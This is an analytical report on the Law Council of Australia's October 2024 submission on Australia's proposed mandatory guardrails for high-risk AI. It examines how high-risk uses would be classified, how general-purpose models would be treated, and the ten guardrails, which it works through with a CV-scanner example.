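# The Law Council of Australia's 2024 submission on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI

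## The consultation and the Law Council's overall position

On 9 October 2024 the Law Council of Australia, the national body of the legal profession, made a submission to the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which was working out how Australia should regulate artificial intelligence. The Department had proposed ten binding duties, which it called guardrails, for organisations that develop or use AI in high-risk settings. Australia had few rules specific to AI, but general statutes on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination applied to it, as did voluntary ethics principles. The Law Council supported the proposal in outline and asked for a framework flexible enough to cope with changes in the technology.

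The full submission, a PDF on the Law Council's website, would not open, so this account relies on two summaries: the Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) and its 25 October news item, *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in High-risk Settings* (2024). It also draws on the Law Council's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2024), a 20 November submission to the Treasury that cites the October submission by page.

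### The Law Council and its members

The Law Council dates from 1933. Its members, known as constituent bodies, are the 16 law societies and bar associations of the states and territories, plus Law Firms Australia. Through them, it represented more than 104,000 lawyers in 2024. Each constituent body has one seat on the 23-member board, which meets quarterly to set policy. The board elects the other six directors, who form an executive that runs the Law Council between meetings.

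The Law Council credited advice on the submission from three constituent bodies (the Queensland Law Society, the Law Society of New South Wales and the Law Institute of Victoria), its Business Law Section and its Futures Committee. According to the Law Council of Australia's *Futures Committee* page, the committee advises on social, technological and regulatory change that affects the profession. In March 2026, seven of its eleven members came from constituent bodies and four sat as experts.

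One piece of that advice is public, the Law Society of New South Wales' *Mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). In this letter of 27 September to the Law Council's chief executive, the Society commented on each proposed guardrail, with help from its Privacy and Data Law Committee. Wording from such letters can pass into the national text almost unchanged. The Society's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), a letter for an earlier round, called for "an interoperable framework that will enable Australian organisations to innovate", and the same words appear in the Law Council's own submission a month later. But the Law Council can also go further than a member does. In its September 2024 letter, the Society weighed three possible forms of legislation without choosing one, and the Law Council later chose one of them. A member's letter is therefore evidence of what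 the Law Council heard, but is evidence of the Law Council's position only where the Law Council's own text makes the same point.

In *Inquiry into the opportunities and impacts of the uptake of artificial intelligence* (2024), a submission of 20 May to a Senate committee, the Law Council of Australia pointed out that every state restricts legal advice to qualified people, but no rule covers generative AI tools that give legal advice or documents directly to the public. The Law Council presented this as a consumer protection issue, which it is, but such a rule would also protect lawyers' own work.

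### From discussion paper to proposals paper

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened its first round of consultation on 1 June 2023 with the discussion paper *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. In *Submission*, a response for the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch, Floreani (2023) described this phase as broad because the Department wanted views on everything from regulation to technical standards and business practices. The Department received more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals, and concluded that current regulatory frameworks did not fully address the risks of AI.

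The government published an interim response on 17 January 2024. The OECD's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2025), an entry in its catalogue of AI policies, records that the government chose to work further on options instead of legislating immediately. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, announced that the government was considering mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings and meant to leave most low-risk uses alone. The possible duties were grouped under testing, transparency and accountability, and the later proposal kept these headings.

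Husic also promised an expert group. It had twelve members and first met on 2 February 2024, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group*, and the Department gave it until 30 June. The Law Council thought this was too short. In 2023 it had asked for a dedicated taskforce that would watch foreign AI laws in operation for 18 months and then recommend reforms, and in May 2024 it told the Senate committee that "longer-term arrangements are required". The Department went ahead on the shorter timetable and said it had developed the guardrails in consultation with the group.

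The proposals paper came out in September together with the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, non-binding guidance in which nine of the ten guardrails match the mandatory ones. Husic announced both in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*. Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) report in *Taking responsibility*, a briefing for the law firm MinterEllison, that the consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October and that 275 submissions had been published by 17 October. Members of the Law Council therefore had about four weeks to read a long paper and advise on it. The New South Wales letter went in a week before the deadline, and the Law Council's submission is dated five days after the deadline.

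### The case for preventive rules

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' 2024 proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, defines a developer as a person or organisation that designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. A deployer supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service, either to outsiders or within its own organisation. A law firm that uses a bought drafting tool on client files would be a deployer, and if it adapted a model to its own precedents, it would also be a developer. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is one that people can use, or adapt, for a variety of purposes, either directly or within other systems. The Department distinguished a model, such as GPT-4, from a system built on it, such as the ChatGPT app.

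Much of the existing law works *ex post*, when an injured person sues or a regulator prosecutes after harm has happened. The Department wanted to add *ex ante* duties, which bind developers and deployers before anyone encounters the product. Existing obligations under laws such as the Privacy Act and the Corporations Act would still apply.

Its first argument was that remedies after the fact often fail where AI is involved. For example, an automated screening tool might reject a job applicant because of her sex, a kind of bias the Department cited from real recruitment software. Even if she has a good claim, it may fail at any of three steps. She has to find out that software made the decision. She then has to prove why it rejected her, although even the system's owner may be unable to trace its reasoning. She also has to work out whether the employer or the company that trained the model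 is at fault, under laws whose drafters mostly assumed that humans make the decisions.

The argument is strong, and it fits the harms the Department could document, such as biased hiring and a false arrest after a faulty facial recognition match. But it does not fully justify pre-market duties. If the problem is that victims cannot see or prove what happened, disclosure and record-keeping would partly solve it, and existing remedies could address the rest.

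The Department relied on its second argument to justify testing and risk management before release. It argued that some harms are too large, too fast or too widespread for compensation to repair. AI could spread harm quickly through an economy or contribute to catastrophe, for instance as a weapon. It could also injure groups and society at large, where there may be no single plaintiff. The Department compared this with pharmaceuticals, chemicals and food safety, where regulators apply the precautionary principle by acting against serious dangers before scientists have established how likely they are. It also noted that Australian law already imposes safety duties for medicines and medical devices before they reach the market.

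The evidence here was thinner. The Department said catastrophic harm was possible but gave no example of it. Its most striking figure was that almost 150,000 new deepfake pornography videos appeared on the 40 most used sites in the first three quarters of 2023, more than in all earlier years combined. That harm is real and money does not undo it, but it comes from people who misuse a tool, and duties on developers and deployers affect those people only indirectly. Precautionary rules can be justified even when there have been few past disasters, since their purpose is to prevent them, but the case for them then depends mainly on judgments about what future systems could do.

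The third argument was about speed, and here the Department quoted an international scientific report on advanced AI, which warned that a legal fix made after the event might already be out of date when it took effect. In 2023 the Law Council had cited the same speed of change to urge caution about *ex ante* rules. It argued that regulators in a fast-moving field find it hard to tell harmful conduct from harmless, and that targeted rules "could become quickly out-dated and stifle innovation". Both points are sound, and together they favour early duties in general terms, such as a duty to assess and manage risk, over early duties that prescribe a technique.

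The Department asked the public how to decide which AI is high-risk, whether the ten guardrails were the right duties, and what kind of law should impose them. It offered six principles for identifying high-risk AI, with a separate category for GPAI. The legislative options were amendments to existing statutes, a framework law, or a standalone AI Act.

### What the Law Council said, and what had changed

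The Law Council called the proposals paper "thoughtfully prepared". It said the paper's premise was that AI offers large benefits but also poses risks that current Australian law may not adequately remedy, and it agreed with "a risk-based approach with an emphasis on preventative measures". It considered it critical that any framework be "flexible and scalable to future technological change", to leave enough room for innovation. In the later summary, the Law Council added that mandatory guardrails across the supply chain and the life of a system "could be effective to reduce the likelihood of harms", and preferred them to a comprehensive AI Act "at this early stage". This contrast is loose, because binding guardrails also need a statute. In November, the Law Council recorded framework legislation as its choice.

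The phrase "flexible and scalable" is less informative than it seems. The Law Council had used the same sentence almost word for word in May 2024, before the ten guardrails were public, so it cannot be a judgement on any of them. In 2023 the Law Council had defined the words more precisely. A flexible framework built on processes organisations already had, such as enterprise risk frameworks and privacy assessments, and a scalable one worked across borders, because data and cloud services are not confined by them. By 2024 both words referred to technological change, a standard that many different laws could meet.

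The Law Council of Australia opposed a comprehensive AI Act in all three submissions, though not equally firmly. In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, the summary of its submission of 17 August 2023, it said the government should expand current legislation, add targeted laws where necessary, and "not seek to explicitly regulate AI via a comprehensive 'AI Act'". The body of that submission, which the Law Council attached to its Senate submission, includes the qualifier "at this time". In May 2024 the Law Council said, without that qualifier, that a single statute on the EU's model was not appropriate for Australia. In October it again limited its objection to the present.

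Other parts of the Law Council's "multi-faceted" approach also stayed the same. It still wanted to start with high-risk AI, borrow selectively from other countries, and reform automated decision-making by government. Robodebt, an automated scheme that did not use AI, had strengthened the case for that reform by raising false debts against welfare recipients. The Law Council repeated these elements in November, citing both its 2023 and October 2024 submissions, but left out the statement opposing an AI Act that had been on the May list. The omission appears to reflect its new preference for framework legislation rather than a change of mind about a comprehensive Act, which the October news item still opposed.

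The Law Council shifted its position on prevention. Its 2023 submission called for a "precautionary approach", but also held that most AI risks needed no upfront restriction or prohibition because suitable incentives to "detect and respond" would deal with them. In May 2024 the Law Council urged the detect-and-respond approach on the Senate committee and warned against prescriptive rules. Five months later it endorsed an emphasis on prevention, and neither summary mentions detect-and-respond.

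The Law Council's earlier reasoning could reconcile its 2023 and 2024 positions. In 2023 it said that upfront restrictions may be unnecessary if significant harm is likely to be detected promptly, money is an appropriate redress, penalties are substantial, and recovery of damages or penalties is likely enough to make firms careful. The Department in effect argues that high-risk AI fails at least three of these four conditions, because opaque systems hide harm, money cannot compensate for some injuries, and problems of proof make recovery doubtful. A lawyer who accepted both the 2023 test and the Department's argument would roughly agree with the Law Council's October position. This is a reconstruction, since the published summaries do not set out that reasoning. The two positions are also closer than their labels suggest, since most of the guardrails require firms to assess, test and document,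 and the Law Council had always favoured compulsory risk assessment.

The Law Council also changed its position on how much evidence the government needed before acting and how much AI the first rules should cover. In 2023 it wanted a thorough gap analysis of existing law and the 18-month study first, with earlier action where evidence already showed a problem. The high-risk practices it singled out then were biometric identification and facial recognition, social scoring, and AI-generated fakes and scams. By October 2024 it saw merit in AI-specific laws for high-risk and general-purpose uses as whole classes, with a "more meaningful review" to follow as evidence accumulated. The definition of "high-risk" matters a great deal under this approach, because the organisations it covers would take on the new duties while the evidence was still coming in.

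## How the proposal decides which AI is high-risk

The Department proposed that developers and deployers classify their own AI using two tests. Under the first, an organisation that knows or can foresee how people will use a system weighs the harm those uses could do. Under the second, a general-purpose model counts as high-risk because nobody can foresee all its uses. The ten guardrails would not apply to AI that meets neither test.

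### The six principles

For known or foreseeable uses, the Department listed five kinds of harm and a sixth principle for measuring them:

- (a) unjustified harm to a person's rights under Australian human rights law or Australia's treaty obligations
- (b) harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety
- (c) adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person
- (d) harm to groups, or to the collective rights of cultural groups
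- (e) harm to the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law
- (f) the severity and extent of the harms in (a) to (e)

Australia has no national charter of rights, and its federal human rights statutes deal mostly with discrimination, so the Department tied principle (a) to international covenants as well. An interference with a right can be justified if it is suitable and necessary for a legitimate objective and the public interest outweighs the harm. Principle (c) draws on EU data protection law. It matters most when people cannot opt out of a system or need it to get housing, finance or another essential service.

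One fault can fall under several principles. The Department cited an AI-driven pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, which led doctors to undertreat them. This harmed the patients' health, disadvantaged them as a group, and arguably infringed their right to equal treatment.

Almost any software could cause some harm of the first five kinds, so principle (f) largely determines which AI is high-risk. The Department suggested that organisations consider who would suffer, how many people and how badly, how likely the harm is, and how well existing measures reduce it. It did not set a threshold or weight the factors. Organisations must consider the principles "as a whole", but it is unclear whether one grave risk, or several moderate ones together, would be enough to make a system high-risk.

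Counting existing safeguards when assessing risk creates another problem. A hospital might decide that its diagnostic tool is not high-risk because a doctor checks every result. But human oversight is one of the guardrails, and if the tool is not classed as high-risk, the hospital has no duty to keep the doctor's checks. It would be safer to classify a system by the harm it could do without safeguards.

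In *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, a response from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, Farthing, Perry and colleagues (2024) accepted the principles but wanted them tighter. Edward Santow, one of the four authors, sat on the government's expert group. The submission would make likelihood part of the test, add financial loss and property damage to principle (b), and count a system's public benefits. The last change is doubtful because a large benefit, though a good reason to permit a dangerous tool, is hardly a reason to excuse it from testing.

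The institute also opposed any blanket exemption for defence and national security, which the Department proposed to treat separately from civilian uses. Defence and security agencies may use some of the most dangerous AI, such as intrusive surveillance tools and autonomous weapons. The institute wanted an independent body to decide exemptions case by case, much as with warrants.

### Working the test on the Department's own cases

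The Department classed an automated CV scanner as high-risk if it determines whether a person is suitable for a job. Such a scanner can keep people out of work and discriminate against whole groups, so principles (a), (c) and (d) apply. The Department also gave recruitment without human intervention as an example of a significant effect under (c).

Suppose an employer has the scanner rank 400 applications, and a recruiter reads only the top 40. Careful employers could disagree about whether this scanner "makes a determination", which is the Department's wording. The better reading is that it has rejected the other 360 people, because they are no better off than if it had turned them down automatically. But the wording also lets an employer conclude in good faith that the software determines nothing, since the recruiter makes every appointment.

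AFMA, the industry association for Australian financial markets, accepted that assessments like those in the guardrails can be appropriate where AI is "the principal basis for making consequential decisions" and existing constraints fall short. That test could separate high-risk uses from others, but the two employers would then argue about whether AI was the "principal" basis for their decisions. The EU AI Act is clearer because its list of high-risk uses expressly includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The Act exempts merely preparatory tasks, but the Department noted that a system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk, so the ranking tool would probably be high-risk.

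The Department said rostering software "could be" high-risk. It was concerned about systems that keep people from working, for instance by ignoring their caring duties. The owner of a café with eight staff would see a bad roster and fix it, but a national retailer might not notice for months that parents of young children were getting fewer shifts. The two businesses could classify the same product differently and both be right, because the extent of the harm differs. The developer's task is harder because it must classify the product before it knows who will buy it. If it prudently assumes that the buyer will be a national retailer, the café buys software that its developer calls high-risk, and it is unclear from the principles whether the café must treat it that way.

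The Department thought software that pre-fills payroll from existing attendance data was unlikely to be high-risk. A worker can check a payslip, and an employer can repay a shortfall. If the law listed financial loss as a harm, as Farthing and colleagues proposed, underpayment would clearly count, and whether the software was high-risk would depend on how many workers lost money and how easily they could recover it.

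The Department also did not regard face recognition that unlocks a personal phone as necessarily high-risk. It contrasted this with retailers' trials of face recognition to combat theft and anti-social behaviour. Phone owners choose the feature and a match only unlocks their phone, whereas shop cameras scan people who may not know about them, and the results can be used for criminal or other profiling. The principles work well here because they distinguish two uses of much the same technology by who bears the consequences.

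### General-purpose models

The Department proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models, which it defined by what they can do, in wording adapted from a Canadian bill. It argued that by the time anyone can foresee a particular harm from such a model, it may be too late to prevent it. It also pointed out that most highly capable models come from overseas, so rules that matched other countries' rules would be cheaper to follow.

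The definition of general-purpose AI is wider than this argument supports. The Department described the category as "advanced, highly-capable" models, but the definition covers any model that people can adapt to various purposes, including a small language model that runs on a laptop. The Department did ask whether the guardrails should apply to all general-purpose models, and whether a compute threshold or a scientific panel might identify the dangerous ones.

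A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Department mentioned 10^25 and 10^26 as possible figures. Running continuously, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 12 days to reach the lower figure and about 116 days to reach the higher one. Two developers can apply such a threshold and get the same answer, whereas they could reach different answers under the six principles. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. Better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, and a model just below the threshold may be as capable as one just above it.

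The EU applies some duties to all general-purpose models and adds others for those that pose "systemic risk". It identifies these models by measures such as their complexity, test results and number of users. Two such tiers would fit the Department's argument better than a single rule for every model, because the heaviest duties would fall on the models whose misuse could do the most damage.

It was also unclear how far down the supply chain the category reached. The University of Sydney asked whether the Department meant to catch every system that uses a general-purpose model or only the models themselves. The university runs several chatbots and agents on such models and did not think them risky enough to need legislation. The Department's proposal referred to models, but its introduction to the guardrails referred to "high-risk GPAI systems". If a law firm uses a bought chatbot to summarise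 its own memos, a rule about models would leave most of the compliance work to the chatbot's developer, while a rule about systems would give the firm a deployer's duties for a trivial task. It would be better to cover the model itself and judge each system built on it by the six principles.

### Principles or a list

The alternative to principles was a list of high-risk uses, as in the EU Act and the Canadian bill. The Department objected that a list may catch harmless uses within a dangerous field. Farthing and colleagues illustrated this with a tool that manages stationery in a hospital. If every use of AI in healthcare were high-risk, the hospital would have to meet all the guardrails to use that tool. Their opposite example was a supermarket that secretly matches customers' faces to social media profiles, which a list would miss if it treated shops as a low-risk setting.

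Both examples are good arguments against listing whole sectors, but the EU list mostly names particular uses. In healthcare, it covers decisions about who is eligible for services and the sorting of emergency calls, but not the stationery tool. A separate entry for remote biometric identification could apply to the supermarket, though it excludes systems that only verify that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone's face unlock. The Canadian bill was broader. It covered AI "in matters relating to health care", which, read literally, could include the stationery tool.

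A well-drafted list can therefore avoid much of the over-capture that worried the Department, but it is less simple. Farthing and colleagues pointed out that every exception weakens a list's main attraction. The EU's exemptions also require the kind of judgment that a list is supposed to avoid, since someone must decide whether a task is "narrow" or "preparatory". The Department's own proposal for general-purpose models is hard to reconcile with its concern about over-capture, because it would cover all such models, including low-risk ones.

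Lists handle uses that their drafters overlooked less well than principles do. The EU list included education, critical infrastructure and border control, all of which the Canadian bill left out. Canada listed the moderation and ranking of online content, which was not on the EU list. A government can amend a list, but until it does, the list doesn't cover a new use, however dangerous. Principles would cover the new use from the start if the organisation assessed it honestly.

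### What the Law Council said, and what New South Wales advised

The Law Council of Australia gave qualified support to AI-specific laws, limited for now to "high-risk and general-purpose AI use cases". This does not necessarily mean it wanted the guardrails to cover every general-purpose model. The phrase "use cases" is also an awkward fit for general-purpose AI, a category the Department based on what models can do. The published summaries of the October submission include no preference between principles and a list for deciding which AI is high-risk.

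In October, the Law Council told the Department that "the gradual introduction of regulations that address high-risk AI" would help to minimise known and unknown risks, a passage it quoted in its November submission on consumer law. This suggests a slower start than applying ten duties to every high-risk system and general-purpose model at once.

In its November submission, the Law Council also complained that the Treasury's definition of an AI system was potentially broad and covered technology that had existed for years, such as machine learning. The Department's definition used the same words, so the complaint applies equally to the proposals paper. The breadth matters less there because the high-risk test excludes most ordinary software, but it still means that many organisations would have to apply the test. Farthing and colleagues suggested using the EU's definition, which would help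 companies that work across borders but would not narrow the scope, since the two definitions are very similar.

The Law Society of New South Wales told the Law Council that it supported principles because they can adapt, but that developers and deployers also needed practical examples. Industries differ in how much risk they accept and how they use AI in decisions, so they may also differ over what counts as an "adverse impact". The Society therefore proposed a non-exhaustive list of examples under each principle, similar to the guidance for the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. The Law Council's summaries do not adopt this proposal.

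Per Capita's *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) sought more certainty through a list of specific high-risk activities, with similar lists for medium and low risk, so that nobody could misclassify an activity. An entry for software that ranks job applicants would end the dispute between the two employers. But the three lists would miss new uses, and the medium-risk list would have no legal effect under a scheme that imposed duties only on high-risk AI.

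The Society's approach copes better with new uses, because a use can be high-risk even if no example covers it. It also largely answers the Department's objection to lists, since an example can guide a decision without dictating it. Its weakness is the placement of the examples. Most employers could work out without an example under the human rights principle that a CV scanner may discriminate. It is harder to judge whether the risk is severe enough to count, which falls under principle (f). The University of Sydney came closer to addressing this when it asked for standard tools to rate severity, extent and likelihood, together with an evolving list of high-risk examples. Examples of uses that fall just short of high-risk, like the Department's payroll case, would also help, but the Society asked only for high-risk ones.

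Even with good guidance, an organisation would still classify its own AI, and it saves money by deciding that the AI is not high-risk. Farthing and colleagues thought even conscientious organisations were likely to make mistakes, and proposed letting a regulator or other independent body confirm or change a classification. A ruling on its own scanner would help the employer with 400 applications more than further examples would. Review would usually be voluntary, though it could be compulsory for uses such as weapons.

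### Prohibited practices

The Department proposed no bans, but asked whether some uses carried an unacceptable risk and pointed to those that the EU already prohibits. The Law Society of New South Wales saw merit in banning a practice if nobody can mitigate the risk, or if the harm would be unacceptable and beyond remedy. It suggested Article 5 of the EU Act as a guide. As the Society summarised it, the article prohibits:

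- subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm
- exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability, with similar results
- social scoring that leads to disproportionate or unrelated penalties
- predictions that a person will offend, except in support of a human assessment based on verifiable facts
- untargeted scraping of the web to build face recognition databases
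- emotion recognition at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- the use of biometrics to infer traits such as race, politics or religion
- live biometric identification by police in public places, with narrow exceptions

The Society worried that "untargeted", "indiscriminate" and "emotional recognition" were open to interpretation, and that organisations might read them in ways that compromised people's rights. For example, a company that copied every face from the websites of a city's running clubs could say that it had targeted runners. A company selling software that flags bored call-centre staff could say that the software measures attention rather than emotion. Precision matters more in a ban than in the definition of high-risk AI, because a firm whose product is wrongly classified as high-risk can still sell it by meeting the guardrails.

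The Society suggested making bans through subordinate legislation (rules that a minister or agency makes under an Act). The government could then change the bans as the technology developed, without a new Act. Farthing and colleagues proposed a similar power for a minister to declare a technology high-risk or prohibited if it restricted human rights without justification. Their example was face recognition that claims to detect a person's emotions or sexual orientation and is used to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

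This flexibility means a minister could ban a product at short notice after developers had spent years on it. The Society asks that each ban come with an explanation of why the risk is unacceptable, which would help other developers judge whether their own products were likely to be banned.

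## The ten guardrails and what the lawyers asked of them

An organisation that classified its AI as high-risk would take on ten duties. The Department divided most of them between developers and deployers, according to who has the information to spot a risk and the power to fix it. A developer knows what data went into a model and can retrain it, while a deployer knows who uses the system and for what. How a developer releases a model also affects who controls it. The developer stays in control if deployers use the model through an API, a link to software running on the developer's own computers, but deployers can alter the model themselves if the developer publishes it.

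The Law Society of New South Wales commented briefly on each duty:

| Guardrail | Developer's duty | Deployer's duty | Law Society of New South Wales' comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish governance policies, staff roles and a compliance strategy; document staff training | Publish the same kind of process, naming who oversees the system in use | Should be a best-practice process |
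| 2. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks, including those inherent in a general-purpose model | Follow the developer's instructions, manage the risks of its own use and watch for new ones | Give examples of suitable processes, especially for final users |
| 3. Data governance | Check the quality and origin of training and test data, and store it securely | Check and protect any data it adds | Set benchmarks for quality, origin and security |
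| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test before release, then monitor and refine | Monitor for new risks | Use accredited testers, who report to an accountable authority in the organisation |
| 5. Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand it and intervene | Train the people who oversee it | Supports |
| 6. Informing people | Build in labels for AI-generated content where feasible | Tell people about AI decisions and interactions, and try to label content | Supports, but clarify the relation to the privacy bill |
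| 7. Challenges | No separate duty | Set up an internal complaints process | Handle challenges promptly and communicate clearly |
| 8. Supply-chain transparency | Explain capabilities, limits and risks to deployers | Report incidents and new risks to the developer | Supports transparency |
| 9. Records | Keep technical records of data, design, training and testing | Keep records of deployment and use | Match external standards, such as archives law |
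| 10. Conformity assessment | Assess compliance before release | Reassess after retraining the system | Use an accredited third party or government, and standard measures |

The Law Council of Australia assessed the guardrails as a set and saw them as reducing the likelihood of harm, which is almost exactly the purpose the Department gave for them. The Society's requests appear in neither of the Law Council's October summaries, so they remain one member's advice.

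The Department found that many existing laws bind businesses that use AI but not the companies that develop it. This is a good reason to cover the whole supply chain, because an employer cannot remove a bias from a model that only the vendor can change.

The boundary between developer and deployer is less clear. An employer that buys a CV scanner and retrains it on records of its past hires may become a developer and take on a developer's testing and record-keeping duties. The Department asked how much adaptation a deployer should be allowed, and noted that the EU draws the line at substantial modification or at selling a system under one's own name. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) raised a harder case, in which a model keeps learning from a deployer's outputs and the deployer becomes a developer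 without deciding to. Misjudging the boundary could also affect who pays for harm. In November, the Law Council of Australia suggested that consumer law might borrow the terms "developer" and "deployer" if it proved unclear who was responsible for AI-generated content.

### Testing the CV scanner

Suppose the CV scanner is high-risk in the earlier example, where the employer's recruiter reads only the top 40 of 400 ranked applications. Guardrail 4 would require the vendor to test it before sale. The Department gave the example of face recognition, whose developers would measure its accuracy for different social groups. The CV scanner's vendor could similarly submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare their rankings.

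After the sale, the employer would monitor the results. If 200 women and 200 men apply and the top 40 consists of 10 women and 30 men, the scanner has selected 5% of the women and 15% of the men. This gap is a good reason to investigate, though it does not prove discrimination, since the two groups may differ in relevant experience. Under guardrail 8, the employer would report the new risk to the vendor, which could check whether other customers see the same gap.

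The Department said that people who oversee a system must be sufficiently qualified, but it set no qualification for those who test one. The Society wanted "persons with accreditation in the subject matter" to do the testing and continue it after release. It is unclear whether the subject matter is AI or recruitment. A statistician could find the gap between 5% and 15%, but a recruitment specialist might be better at judging whether the job's real requirements explain it.

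The request could also shift work onto deployers. The Department gave them a duty to monitor, which a human resources team could do with a spreadsheet. If continuing tests required an accredited person, a small employer would have to hire one. It would make more sense to place the testing duty on the vendor and have the employer supply its results. Accreditation would take time in any case, because there are no agreed professional standards for AI auditors and no body to enforce them, as the Australian Information Industry Association pointed out.

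Under guardrail 4, the Society also asked that testers report to an accountable authority within the organisation. This would cost less than its other request and could start at once. Guardrail 1 already requires clear reporting lines. Without the rule the Society wants, the team that chose the scanner could see the figures and keep using it. If the figures had to go to an executive with the power to suspend the scanner, that person would have to answer for ignoring them.

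### Telling the applicant

Guardrail 6 would require the employer to tell applicants when AI makes or informs a decision about them. Even an employer that says the recruiter makes every decision could hardly deny that the ranking informs those decisions. The vendor would have a smaller role. If its software also wrote the rejection emails, it would have to include a way to label them as AI-generated where technically feasible. The Department required only "best efforts" at labelling because even the best watermarks, hidden markers that software can detect, have technical weaknesses.

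The Society supported this guardrail but wanted to know how it would fit with the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2024, then before Parliament. The bill required organisations to disclose in their privacy policies whether they used personal information in automated decisions. Parliament has since passed it, and according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), the disclosure duty takes effect on 10 December 2026.

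The two duties partly overlap. A privacy policy is a general document that few job applicants read, whereas the guardrail would require the employer to inform the people affected. But the privacy rule can cover automated decisions that do not involve AI or are not high-risk. Without guidance, an employer might think that a line in its privacy policy satisfied both duties. A short notice on the application form, with a link to the policy, would be a sensible way to meet both, but the Society asked only for clarity. The Society's journal, LSJ (2026), reports that in June 2026 two of the Society's committees contributed to a Law Council submission on the privacy regulator's guidance about automated decisions.

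Only telling the applicant that an AI system is in use may not help them much. The Law Council observed in its November submission that consumers who know this may still struggle to work out who is responsible for the system's decisions.

### Challenges and records

Under guardrail 7, a rejected applicant could complain to the employer. The employer would have to make someone responsible for human intervention when people complain, and give the applicant enough information to challenge the decision meaningfully. The Department listed no duty here for the vendor, but the employer may not know why the scanner ranked her CV 212th. The information the vendor gives the employer under guardrail 8 describes how the system works in general, and may not explain a particular result. A duty on vendors to help answer complaints would fill this gap.

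The Department set no time limit for dealing with a complaint. The Society asked for guidelines to ensure timely handling and clear communication, but did not suggest a number of days. Timing matters in recruitment because an applicant who complains may still get an interview if a person reads her CV within a few days, but she cannot get the job if the employer fills it in three weeks and takes six to answer her.

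The Law Council has also asked for an affordable way to challenge automated decisions, though not in its comments on guardrail 7. In November it repeated its support for an Australian Human Rights Commission proposal to presume that an organisation responsible for a decision is legally liable for it, even if AI made the decision. The Law Council said this must come with "a clear and cost-effective mechanism for recourse or review". It also thought consumers who cannot reach a human through a company's chatbot should be able to request a telephone number. An internal complaints process would cost the applicant little, but the employer would be judging its own decision.

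If the applicant took her case to a regulator or court, she would need evidence. The records the Department listed under guardrail 9 mostly describe the system, including its design, data, test results and safeguards. Deployers would also keep records "relevant to the system's deployment and use", but the Department did not say whether these included each applicant's ranking or how long an employer should keep them.

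The Society's request that records follow external standards could help with this. Its examples, the Archives Act 1983 and New South Wales' State Records Act 1998, apply to public bodies and control when officials may destroy records. A similar rule for high-risk AI could require the employer to keep each ranking until the time limit for a discrimination claim had passed. It would also resolve a conflict with the Privacy Act, which generally requires organisations to destroy personal information they no longer need unless another law requires them to keep it. But much of archives law exists to preserve the history of government, so a private employer doesn't need all of it. The Department was already worried that record-keeping would burden small and medium-sized businesses, and suggested that they might keep less detailed documents, as in the EU.

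### Who should certify compliance

A conformity assessment is a check that a system complies with the guardrails. Under guardrail 10, the vendor would complete one before selling the scanner and repeat it periodically. The assessment would draw on the vendor's records and its published accountability process, and the vendor could advertise the certificate. The employer would need a new assessment if it retrained the scanner. The rejected applicant would receive nothing directly. She could see whether the scanner was certified, but a certificate would not show that the scanner had treated her fairly.

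The Department left open whether developers, third parties or public authorities would do the assessment. The Society wanted accredited third parties, government entities or regulators to do it, rather than the organisations themselves. This request would change the scheme more than any of the Society's others. Developers and deployers would already decide whether their AI was high-risk. If they could also certify their own compliance, a vendor might sell a scanner that no one outside the company had examined. The proposal is stricter than EU law, which generally lets developers of recruitment software assess their own systems.

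The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, opposed mandatory third-party audits under guardrails 4 and 10. It cited the lack of standards for auditors and argued that untested requirements could keep AI systems off the market and that smaller businesses might lack the resources for outside verification. Its members would pay for the audits, so it has a financial interest in the outcome, and it gave no estimate of the cost. But the Department had conceded that there might not be enough qualified assessors at first.

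The cost of outside assessment would mainly be a problem for small developers. If assessing a CV scanner cost $50,000, a vendor with 500 customers could recover this by charging each of them $100, but a start-up with five customers would need $10,000 from each. The problem would get worse for small developers that updated their products often, since any change that significantly affected compliance would require a new assessment. A small employer that bought a certified scanner and did not retrain it would need no assessment of its own.

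The Association would let companies rely on internal processes if they had the capacity to meet the standards. This would favour large companies, which are more likely to have that capacity. Its other proposals, which include public funding for testing and audits, tax relief, and regulatory sandboxes, would do more for small firms. In a sandbox, businesses could try out AI in real conditions before they had to comply in full. A sandbox for the scanner would need care, because real applicants could miss out on jobs during the trial. The vendor could avoid this by running the scanner alongside a recruiter who did not see its rankings.

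The Association also wanted Australia to align its assessments with those of the EU and Canada and with international standards. Alignment would save vendors from paying twice for much the same work, but it should not replace local testing, because a scanner that treats European applicants fairly may still disadvantage Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander applicants.

Confidentiality is a weaker objection to outside scrutiny. The Association feared that disclosing training data would reveal trade secrets, and argued that testing a model's outputs is a better guide to how well it will perform. Output tests would be the better way to find a gap between men and women in the scanner's rankings, but they would not show whether the vendor had obtained its training CVs lawfully, which guardrail 3 also covers. An assessor bound by confidentiality could check that without publishing the data.

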